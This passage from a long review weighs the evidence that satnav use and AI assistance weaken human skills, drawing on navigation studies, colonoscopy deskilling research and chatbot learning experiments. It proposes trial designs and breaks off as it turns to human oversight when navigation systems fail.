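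Of the other five studies, only the four that compared people's everyday satnav habits bear on whether long-term use weakens a general ability. Miola and colleagues count all four as negative, but that is doubtful for one of them. In *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) showed 108 Chinese students a three-dimensional street map with one building marked. After 15 seconds the map disappeared, and the students had to find the building on a rotated map drawn from above. Those who felt more dependent on satnavs found it as often and as quickly as the others.

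More dependent students tended to pause their eyes on more points while searching (a correlation of 0.20), which Yan and colleagues treat as a sign of less efficient search, but the link was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Dependence showed no link with the share of buildings that students found. That share is arguably the study's best measure of navigation, because in a pilot study it correlated strongly with people's self-rated sense of direction (0.63).

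The wayfinding result is weak evidence about unaided ability, because eight of the nine experiments measured people while they were using the device. The satnav helped in six of the eight. For example, drivers made fewer errors with it than with printed directions, and people got out of a maze faster. In the other two, people with a phone did worse than people with a paper map. The pooled figure of 0.07 therefore mostly measures how well satnavs work. The ninth experiment tested people before and after three months with smart glasses, but Miola and colleagues' reference list does not mark it as one of the 18 they pooled.

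The link between satnav use and a poor sense of direction comes mostly from comparing one questionnaire with another, and people who think they navigate badly are likely to say they need a satnav. Even in the Montreal study, where drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction were unrelated to their hours of satnav use, those who felt more dependent on satnavs rated themselves lower.

Miola and colleagues rated 16 of the 23 studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. None of the experiment reports mentioned keeping participants or researchers unaware of who was in which group, and only one gave evidence that its measures were reliable.

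A meta-analysis of 23 studies concludes that the relationship runs both ways, with poorer navigators using satnavs more and "thus weakening their navigation abilities". The first claim is plausible, but a meta-analysis of this literature cannot show the second. Only two of the studies, the Montreal study (which retested 13 drivers) and the smart-glasses study, tested the same people months or years apart. Pooling the rest gives a more precise estimate of how closely satnav use and navigation ability are related, but doesn't show which came first.

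### Adjusting for ability

Some researchers have tried to separate cause from selection with statistics. In *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities* (2019), Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues proposed that satnav use affects learning through its effect on two skills, mental rotation (turning an object round in the mind) and perspective-taking (imagining a scene from a different position). People who reported using satnavs more did worse on these skills, and people who did worse on these skills learned less about a virtual environment. Once they took both skills into account, satnav use had no separate link with learning. They concluded that satnav use affects an ability that the two skills share.

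This kind of analysis, called mediation, can't show which way the cause runs when researchers measure everything at the same time. Suppose that satnav use correlates −0.3 with mental rotation, and that mental rotation correlates 0.5 with learning a place. Satnavs might weaken rotation, and weak rotation might hamper learning. Or people who are bad at rotation might both choose satnavs and learn places poorly. Either way, use and learning should correlate at −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15, and that correlation disappears after adjusting for rotation.

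The two explanations can only be judged on plausibility, and selection is slightly more plausible. Someone who struggles to rotate a map mentally would understandably prefer spoken instructions. It is less clear how following those instructions would make someone worse at mentally rotating drawings of blocks, although people who give up maps do lose one way of practising.

Ruginski and colleagues also adjusted for how well people thought they navigated, and the relationship remained. But adjusting for an imperfect measure of ability removes only part of the effect of ability. Suppose satnavs do no harm at all, and true ability correlates −0.4 with satnav use and 0.5 with a test score. Use and test score will then correlate at −0.20, the typical figure from Montreal. Now suppose researchers adjust for a self-rating that correlates 0.5 with true ability. The self-rating will correlate −0.20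 with use and 0.25 with the test score, so the adjusted correlation is:

(−0.20 − (−0.20 × 0.25)) / √((1 − 0.20²) × (1 − 0.25²)) = −0.15 / 0.95 = −0.16

About four-fifths of the false effect remains. Sugimoto and colleagues point out that unskilled people tend to overestimate their abilities the most, so self-ratings may also be least accurate among poor navigators.

In 2019, Ishikawa found that people who had used in-car satnavs for longer were poorer at wayfinding. This link is harder to attribute to prior ability, because he adjusted for spatial aptitude test scores as well as self-ratings, which would have removed more of the effect of prior ability than self-ratings alone. However, his participants used a phone or a paper map, so the study measured how well they found their way in a new place with an aid, not without one.

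Topete and colleagues tried to replicate Ruginski and colleagues' mediation result and failed. Among 188 students, dependence on satnavs had almost no correlation with mental rotation (−0.12). Among 61 others, those who depended more on satnavs made slightly larger errors in perspective-taking, but the correlation (0.18) was not significant. The first result is stronger evidence because it comes from three times as many people. However, the two teams measured slightly different things. Ruginski and colleagues asked one question about how often people used a satnav, while Topete and colleagues asked eight about how much people depended on one.

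### Who comes to rely on a satnav

People may choose satnavs for reasons other than poor ability. In *How anxiety and growth mindset are linked to navigation ability*, He and Hegarty (2020) developed questionnaires with 123 people and tested a model of the answers with 150. People who felt less anxious about finding their way explored new places more and relied less on satnavs. These two habits accounted for part of the link between low anxiety and high self-rated ability.

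People who fear getting lost have a reason to use a satnav before they lose any skill. The same fear would keep them off unfamiliar streets, so they would get less practice even without satnavs. Anxiety could therefore cause both heavy satnav use and poor navigation. But He and Hegarty did not test how well anyone navigated, and declining ability could itself make a person anxious. Topete and colleagues found the same pattern among 249 people, with a correlation of 0.43 between anxiety and satnav dependence, and they suggest that anxiety, satnav use and lack of practice may reinforce each other.

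In their survey, people with a good sense of direction and people with a poor one also reported using turn-by-turn guidance less as a place became more familiar, and by a similar amount. Heavy users therefore still get some practice on the roads they know. They lose more practice in new places, where they would otherwise have to read a map or learn the layout from scratch.

Yan and colleagues considered impulsiveness as another cause. They found that more impulsive students felt slightly more dependent on satnavs (0.22), and they argue that impulsiveness, by increasing this dependence, affects how people search a map. This is another mediation analysis of a single comparison, so it has the same weakness as Ruginski's.

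In one study of young Italian drivers, those with stronger spatial skills used satnavs more, the reverse of the usual pattern. Nori, Zucchelli and colleagues (2022), in *GPS Digital Nudge to Limit Road Crashes in Non-Expert Drivers*, gave six spatial tasks to 88 drivers with an average age of 21 and about two and a half years of driving experience. The researchers had expected drivers with weaker spatial skills to use satnavs more. Drivers who used satnavs more also rated their sense of direction and their knowledge of the town more highly.

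Nori and colleagues infer that satnavs improve a driver's sense of direction, but a single comparison cannot show this. Miola and colleagues add that the simple correlation between satnav use and sense of direction in Nori's study was not significant. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that selection always exaggerates the harm. If capable young drivers are keener on satnavs, perhaps because they are keener on driving or technology, selection would hide some of the harm that satnavs did to them.

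The largest test of older people suggests that they use satnavs because of how confident they are in finding their way. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) covered 895 British drivers with an average age of 71. About 82% used a satnav, though most did so rarely or only on some journeys. The drivers took online tests of memory and of orientation in a virtual supermarket, and rated their own ability to find their way while driving.

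Frequent users still rated themselves lower but scored no worse after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The sample was large enough to reliably detect correlations of about 0.1, so finding no link between satnav use and scores is good evidence against a large effect on these tests. Drivers who kept the satnav on even for familiar journeys made the smallest errors on one of the orientation measures, although the differences between groups were not significant.

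The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that people turn to satnavs because they lack confidence, not ability. The other is that these drivers formed their spatial skills before satnavs became common, so their scores reflect a lifetime of finding their own way. If the second is right, the study is evidence against skill atrophy in older people, but it doesn't show whether younger people ever acquire the skill. The tests are also limited because none of them required anyone to learn a real neighbourhood.

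Selection could explain an apparent benefit of satnavs in the same survey. Among drivers with weaker orientation scores, those who used a satnav drove an average of about 6,400 miles a year, and those who didn't drove about 5,000. The researchers conclude that satnavs help poor navigators keep driving and recommend them to older people. They may be right, but people who drive further also have more use for a satnav. The team recruited these drivers for a study that follows people over time, so later tests could show whether satnav use or mileage changed first.

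Comparing generations, rather than satnav users and non-users, avoids one kind of selection because people do not choose when they are born. If adults who grew up with satnavs navigated worse than earlier generations did at the same age, poor navigators' preference for satnavs could not explain the gap. The survey of 1,065 adults by He and colleagues, described earlier, does not allow this comparison because they questioned everyone at about the same time and did not test navigation.

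### Three months with smart glasses

Only one team appears to have given people a satnav for months and tested their unaided navigation before and after, alongside a group without one. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, recruited 44 healthy Czech volunteers who were interested in new technology. Six dropped out and the researchers excluded five for poor brain scans, leaving 17 who wore the satnav glasses and 16 who did not. Their average age was 29, and 27 of the 33 were men.

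The glasses had a small screen that displayed directions from a navigation app. Fajnerová and colleagues asked the wearers to use the app for at least three hours a week for three months, in unfamiliar places if possible. They asked the other group to find their way in new places as often as they could, without any device.

The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. For example, they chose wearers by how willing people were to use the glasses intensively, and put people who already wore spectacles in the comparison group. People eager to navigate with a gadget for three months may differ from others in ability or in how they usually travel. The comparison group was also told to practise more than usual, so a gap between the groups could come from that extra practice rather than from harm to the wearers. The researchers had no log of how much the comparison group explored.

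The researchers logged how people used the glasses, which few studies of satnavs have done. The glasses recorded position, movement and tilt, which showed whether someone was wearing them or carrying them in a bag. On average, people wore the glasses for 52.5 hours and ran the navigation app for 33 hours, but they spent only 14.9 hours walking or cycling with the glasses on and the app following their position. That is little more than an hour a week, and a commuter who followed a satnav for half an hour a day would reach the same total in a month. Wearers blamed their low use almost entirely on technical faults. The researchers had to replace five people's glasses, and others complained of crashes, poor signals and a bad fit.

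Before and after the three months, everyone learned a small virtual city with a satnav-like map on the screen. They then had to find their way between places without the map and point towards where they had started. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much the directness of their routes or the accuracy of their pointing changed. The wearers did improve more than the others at pointing while the map was on the screen. So the glasses may have made people slightly better at using a map display, but had no detectable effect on unaided navigation.

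The study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Researchers measure a difference between two groups by d, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals vary. For 80% power, the smallest detectable d is:

d = 2.80 × √(1/17 + 1/16) = 2.80 × 0.35 = 0.98

A difference of one standard deviation would put the average wearer below about 84% of the comparison group, which is more than anyone would expect from 15 hours of directions. A correlation of 0.2, typical of the Montreal results, corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. If the glasses had done that much harm, a study of this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

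The brain scans gave a more striking but less reliable result. Fajnerová and colleagues scanned people at rest and measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two parts of the brain rises and falls together. They first identified the regions most clearly connected to the hippocampus, then checked whether those connections had changed. The connections weakened slightly in the wearers and strengthened slightly in the comparison group.

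They checked 63 connections of the right hippocampus and 60 of the left, and found 15 in which the two groups had changed differently at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about six. They calculate that 15 or more would arise by chance about once in 800 times if the tests were independent. But they acknowledge that the tests may not be, since activity in one region tends to resemble activity in its neighbours. Noise in a few people's scans could shift many connections at once. None of the changes was significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

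Other details weaken the case that the glasses caused the changes. The researchers had predicted an effect only on the right hippocampus, but found about as much on the left. They also tested whether five connections had changed more in people who had used the glasses longer. Only one gave a significant correlation (0.50), and it would not remain significant after correcting for five tests. The groups' connectivity also differed before anyone put on the glasses. If the wearers happened to start with unusually strong connections and the others with unusually weak ones, both groups would tend to move back towards the average, producing results like these.

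Fajnerová and colleagues call the scans exploratory and the findings preliminary. They suggest that the brain might change before behaviour does, so that longer use would eventually show up in the navigation tests. That is possible, but they would need to follow people for longer to show it.

### A trial that could settle the direction of cause

A decisive trial would assign satnav use at random. Anxious people, impulsive people and poor navigators would then be about equally common in both groups, whether or not anyone had measured those traits. The trial would also have to last a year or more, since the claim is about gradual loss, and test people's unaided navigation in unfamiliar places.

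Most adults already use satnavs, so it is most practical to recruit regular users and ask a randomly chosen half to give up turn-by-turn guidance for the year, while the rest carry on as before. Those giving it up could still plan with a map that didn't show their position. Unlike the smart-glasses researchers, the team should not tell either group to explore more. If satnav use holds ability down, the people who gave it up should navigate better at the end. If both groups did equally well, satnavs might be harmless, or the damage might be permanent. Distinguishing between these would require a second trial of people who had not yet come to rely on a satnav, such as new drivers.

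Phones could record how much guidance people used, which would be more accurate than asking them. Topete and colleagues recommend this for future work. At the start of the study, after six months and at the end, each person would explore an unfamiliar district for a fixed time, then walk back to where they began, point to places out of sight and find a short cut. People would visit the districts in different orders, so that an easy district would not favour one group. The scorers would not know who had given up the satnav. Some tasks should come with a map and some without, because the large Sea Hero Quest study, which found no link with satnav reliance, let people study a map first.

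Repeating the final test after both groups had spent two weeks without guidance would help show whether people had lost the ability to navigate or only the habit of looking around.

The number of people needed in each group, n, depends on the size of the difference:

n = 2 × (2.80 / d)²

| True difference (d) | Equivalent correlation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 392 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 98 |
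| 0.6 | 0.29 | 44 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 16 |

An effect size (d) of 0.4 is a sensible target because it matches the correlations from Montreal, and detecting it takes about 100 people in each group. The smart-glasses study was about the right size to detect a d of 1.0.

Adjusting for first scores would reduce the number of people needed from 100 per group to about 74, if people's first and last scores correlated at 0.5. But if one in five people dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 123 per group, and if only 26% came back, as in Montreal, they would have to recruit nearly 380.

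If a quarter of the people who had agreed to give up guidance kept using it as before, the average difference would shrink from 0.4 to 0.3, and the trial would need about 174 people per group. An unreliable test would also increase the number needed. If half the variation in scores were noise, a true difference of 0.4 would look like 0.28, and the number per group would double from 98 to 196. Researchers could reduce the noise by giving each person many test trials in several districts, instead of the three in Ishikawa's study.

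If a trial had 100 people per group and measured no difference at the end, the 95% interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.28 standard deviations. That would rule out an effect as large as the Montreal correlations suggest, at least over a year in people who already used satnavs. It would not rule out a smaller yearly loss that added up over decades, which no trial of practical length could detect.

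## Whether AI assistance weakens skills in medicine, programming and study

Nobody has run such a trial with satnavs, but researchers have come closer with AI. Some clinics switch an AI on for some patients and off for others, so the same doctors work both with and without it. In online experiments, researchers can give a chatbot to a random half of the volunteers, then take it away and test everyone without it.

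The three claims about satnavs can also be made about AI. A student who has a chatbot write an essay may remember little of it, much as a walker following a satnav learns little about the streets. A doctor with decades of practice may lose the ability to spot disease unaided, a case of skill atrophy. A beginner who always has an AI to ask may never learn to do the work. Most experiments on AI and skills have studied learning, and almost all the direct tests of experts have involved one medical procedure, colonoscopy.

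### Nineteen doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the video live and mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

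Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so doctors could not choose which patients to use it for. The researchers used past records to compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after its arrival, while doctors were getting used to it. All nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

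Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference to this result. Only four doctors improved.

Satnav research has no close equivalent to this evidence from experts doing their ordinary work. The Montreal drivers took their unaided tests in virtual mazes.

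With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a higher rate than without it in the same months but lower than before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues think a loss of skill might help explain why randomised trials find that AI improves detection, because the doctors in those trials also work with AI on other days and may have become worse at working without it. The figures could also mean that something else lowered detection for everyone that winter and the AI made up part of the loss.

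### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the clinics filled the free appointments from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

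The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and older people have far more adenomas. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it could miss differences within each group. More than a third of patients had no recorded reason for their examination. In defence of their result, Budzyń and colleagues point out that the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate because doctors find adenomas more often in men.

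The five women among the nineteen doctors also account for much of the fall, though they did only about a quarter of the examinations. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could easily explain. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them the women's. Some of the women's high starting rate may have been luck, in which case it would have dropped anyway. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could also explain why detection fell furthest at the clinics with the highest starting rates.

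Margondai and colleagues report an objection from a critic named Ahmad that two other measures, the average number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced ones, did not decline significantly. The first point is weak, because the average number of adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the detection rate. The fall missed significance only because the counts vary so much from patient to patient. The second point is stronger, because doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as often as before (0.06 per examination). If the doctors did get worse, they seem to have missed mainly small growths.

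Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. These are changes in effort and attention, so the Polish doctors, like a satnav user who has got out of the habit of looking around, might have recovered quickly if they had known they would be working without AI from then on.

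In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless unless hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. But the Polish records show no sign that the doctors got better at anything else.

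Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters in the same issue. They called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for clinical trials to establish whether the effect is real. They did not discuss the patients or the workload again, which they had already listed among the study's limitations.

### Follow-up in Japan and Norway

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors only in the Polish study. Two other relevant colonoscopy studies did not find a loss of skill.

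Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, and staff divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. After matching patients on their characteristics, the researchers analysed 4,712 examinations. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

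An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the Japanese study the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill doctors. It contrasted this with the fall in the Polish study, which it wrongly said was largest among less experienced doctors. All nineteen doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced. The editorial also noted that developers of the AI system had worked on the Japanese study.

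*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, raises a more serious difficulty. Doctors in the rooms without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers as doctors in the rooms with it, as well as more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to miss, so the patients in the two kinds of room may have differed despite the matching. If sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, unaided detection would look better than it was. This could hide a decline over the three years only if the imbalance grew.

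The best test so far comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* in advance, and had thirteen doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced and seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Together they did 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because Norway's national register records this without waiting for laboratory results.

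| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors, either while it was on or afterwards. The odds ratio comparing their last phase with their first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so their true rate after using AI could have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%. A fall as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) would have taken them to about 21%. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a fall of that size, but not against a smaller one.

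Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues expected the gain to last after they took the AI away, but most of it did not. Adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as in the first (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). The 36.3% in the table overstates the retained gain because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so colleagues who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of the total.

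That is reassuring about atrophy, but less so about learning. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors had on average been in the study for well over a year and had done many more colonoscopies. Trainees might be expected to improve in that time, but these showed no detectable improvement. Their last patients were also older than their first (median age 61, compared with 56), which should have made polyps easier to find. No group of trainees worked without AI throughout, so the study cannot show whether the AI slowed their learning or they would have levelled off anyway.

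The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible, because the Polish measure included adenomas of any size and the Norwegian one left out the smallest polyps. If doctors who are used to AI become careless about tiny growths, the Polish measure would fall and the Norwegian one might not. This carelessness would also explain why the Polish doctors found advanced adenomas as often as before.

Doctors also differ in how much they use the AI. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed thirteen Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert. Those in mid-career mostly used the system as a safety net, and most of those late in their careers had stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. The interviews did not measure skill, and thirteen people are too few to show how common each pattern is. But if experts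 mostly ignore the AI, removing it should affect their performance little, which fits the Norwegian result. That would also make the fall in the Polish study harder to attribute to reliance on AI, since those doctors were also highly experienced.

### Beginners who learn with an assistant

There is more reason for concern about people still learning a skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. They say that a tutor version that gave pupils structured support "partially mitigated" the harm, which suggests that what the pupils did with the assistant mattered more than whether they had one. They also cite a randomised study of undergraduates by Barcaui, who found lasting harm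 to performance after coursework with AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers. According to the summary in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), AI help weakened their understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Programmers who stayed mentally engaged while using the AI still learned. These losses matter more than slower typing would, because programmers need to read and debug code to check what an AI has written.

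With 52 people split into two equal groups, this experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, by the formula applied to the smart-glasses study, so it may also exaggerate the effects it found. The link between engagement and learning may also reflect selection, because the programmers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked it for explanations may have been keener to learn.

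Both experiments studied beginners, who had no earlier mastery to lose, so neither measured skill atrophy. Some medical educators use "never-skilling" for the long-term danger that beginners never acquire a skill. A test soon after practice cannot show that this happens, because a pupil who falls behind on one topic in one term may catch up in the next.

The closest parallel to learning less about a place with a satnav is an essay experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which Margondai and colleagues describe. Fifty-four people wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no help. After the first session, 83% of the chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written, which is to be expected if the chatbot wrote most of it. Critics have published a comment documenting problems in the analysis, and Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at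 most".

Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 adults who use generative AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about their tasks. Another survey of adults, by Gerlich, found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially the youngest. Like the surveys of satnav users, these don't show that the technology weakens skills, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

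### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans, assigning the AI at random to avoid selection bias. In the first, people solved fifteen fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. For the first twelve, one group had a sidebar chatbot already loaded with the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated this with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

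| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with a chatbot could solve three by copying its answers. This excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, leaving more weak mathematicians in the AI group. The researchers identified this flaw and corrected it in the second experiment by excluding people based on the test beforehand. The gap then shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

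In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had AI. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who had ignored the chatbot solved 89%. All the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy questions, so it would not have detected differences in how hard people were willing to work. Liu and colleagues say these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

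Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to add fractions. The AI group did worse partly because the others had just solved eleven or twelve problems by themselves and had warmed up. Missed practice explains less in the reading experiment, since five questions are unlikely to make anyone a better reader. There, people who had been getting instant answers may have been less willing to work through a passage. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so doing it themselves feels like more effort. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers.

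The researchers tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the effect could have worn off by the next morning. They warn that it could instead build up with daily use, but their experiments did not test this.

Wu and colleagues ran a longer experiment in which they paid people for correct answers to logic puzzles. In each puzzle, people had to put six objects in order according to five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with or without access to AI, and then alone again. Each time people asked the AI for help, it revealed the correct position of one object and they lost a few points, with some people losing more per request than others. The researchers analysed data from 124 people.

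All three groups improved with practice, but the group with cheap access to AI improved least. Its speed, measured in correctly placed objects per minute, rose by 1.32 between the first and last phases, compared with 1.66 for the group with expensive access and 1.95 for the group with none. The evidence that cheap access slowed improvement relative to no access is weak, because Wu and colleagues used a one-tailed test at the 10% level, and a conventional two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.2. In the last phase, the three groups placed objects equally accurately, though the group that had used cheap access took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without access.

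Of the 82 people with access to AI, 33 never asked it for help. Wu and colleagues found that those who asked did worse in the last phase than those who did not, but participants chose whether to ask. In a statistical model of each person's ability, the number of requests did not appear to matter after adjusting for how long people worked on a puzzle before asking. Those who spent more of their time working alone improved more. This agrees with the results of the fraction experiments and of Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers, although the people who persevered may have been those who would have learned fastest anyway.

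Wu and colleagues also used people's performance while the AI was available to predict how well they would do alone. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who had not. An employer or teacher who judges someone by their AI-assisted work will likewise tend to overestimate what that person can do alone. Studies of AI at work often find that less experienced people gain most, but those gains come while people are using the AI, so they do not show whether the workers have learned anything. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors also gained most, but they were no better than before once the AI was gone.

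### Six months with ChatGPT

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university institute three times in six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. They report that accuracy fell from 95.2% to 47.8%, which could be read as a loss of skill.

The fall from 95.2% to 47.8% is between the easiest and hardest problems, not over time. In each survey, people answered four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem. They could use ChatGPT throughout, so the scores do not measure what anyone could do unaided. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, some of whom joined or left along the way, and there was no comparison group.

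The study also asked ChatGPT users whether they thought its solutions were correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, belief that the solution was right exceeded actual accuracy by about 35 percentage points. This is evidence of misplaced confidence, not lost skill, and the confidence was self-reported. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people could find an error in a solution.

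### How the evidence compares with satnavs

The evidence on AI is stronger than the satnav evidence in some ways. Liu's experiments were randomised, tested people unaided and had hundreds of participants. The colonoscopy researchers counted what experts found in real patients, whereas the Montreal study relied on drivers' estimates of how often they used satnavs.

No AI study yet combines random assignment with a long period of use. The experiments on fractions and puzzles lasted an hour at most, and the colonoscopy studies that lasted months or years did not randomly choose which doctors would have AI. The Polish trial randomised by date, so every doctor worked with the AI. That design can show whether AI helps on the day, but without a comparison group of doctors it can't show whether AI changes their skills. To test that, researchers would have to give AI to a random half of the doctors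 for a year, then switch it off and compare the two groups. Budzyń and colleagues have called for a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI.

Even fewer studies have tested other experts. For working programmers, Margondai and colleagues found industry data and self-reports but no causal evidence that AI has weakened their skills. Automation has been studied for longer in aviation, where it has weakened pilots' thinking skills more than their handling of the controls. AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject. Their search would miss work by psychologists and doctors, who publish elsewhere.

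### A tool for one task and a tool for any task

Like a satnav, the AI in the colonoscopy studies does one narrow job, but it leaves more to its user because the doctor still steers the camera and decides whether a marked spot is an adenoma. Unlike a lost satnav user, a doctor who misses a growth may not find out for years, if ever. Doctors could therefore lose skill without noticing, and clinics would have to count detections made without AI to find out.

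Margondai and colleagues point out that notebooks and calculators took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can do the composing too. A driver who follows a satnav still plans meals, writes letters and argues with colleagues unaided, but someone who hands all of these to a chatbot has fewer chances to practise thinking things through. They consider this a reason why generative AI might not repeat the reassuring record of calculators, but call it a hypothesis with limited early support.

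A chatbot's breadth could also make it less harmful than a satnav. A satnav gives the next turn whatever the driver wants to learn, but a chatbot can explain, give a hint or check an attempt. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with chess players in which the effect of AI help depended on whether it told them what to do or directed their attention. A chatbot can do either, so its effect depends a lot on what people ask it to do. In the second fractions experiment, where people could use the chatbot however they liked, most mainly asked for the answers.

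## What a person needs in order to oversee an AI that fails, goes offline or is wrong

People who mostly ask a chatbot for answers may get by while it works and its answers are right. When it fails, somebody has to notice the error, diagnose the cause and take over the work. That person also needs to know when to trust the chatbot, because nobody can check everything it produces. Someone can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a taxi passenger may notice that the driver is going the wrong way without knowing the right way.

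A satnav can lose its signal, give bad directions, or show a false position with no sign of error. Each of these failures tests a different mix of abilities.

### When the signal disappears

Jamming drowns satellite signals in radio noise, so receivers cannot calculate their position. *Positioning service fails in Poland as GPS jams* (China Daily, 2026) reports that disruption to GPS and similar systems surged in Poland in the summer of 2026, and that the country's National Institute of Telecommunications blamed an external source. *No direction home* (Combs, 2026) reported in December that navigation problems had surged and put the public at risk, although the article features the head of TrustPoint, a company that sells a remedy.

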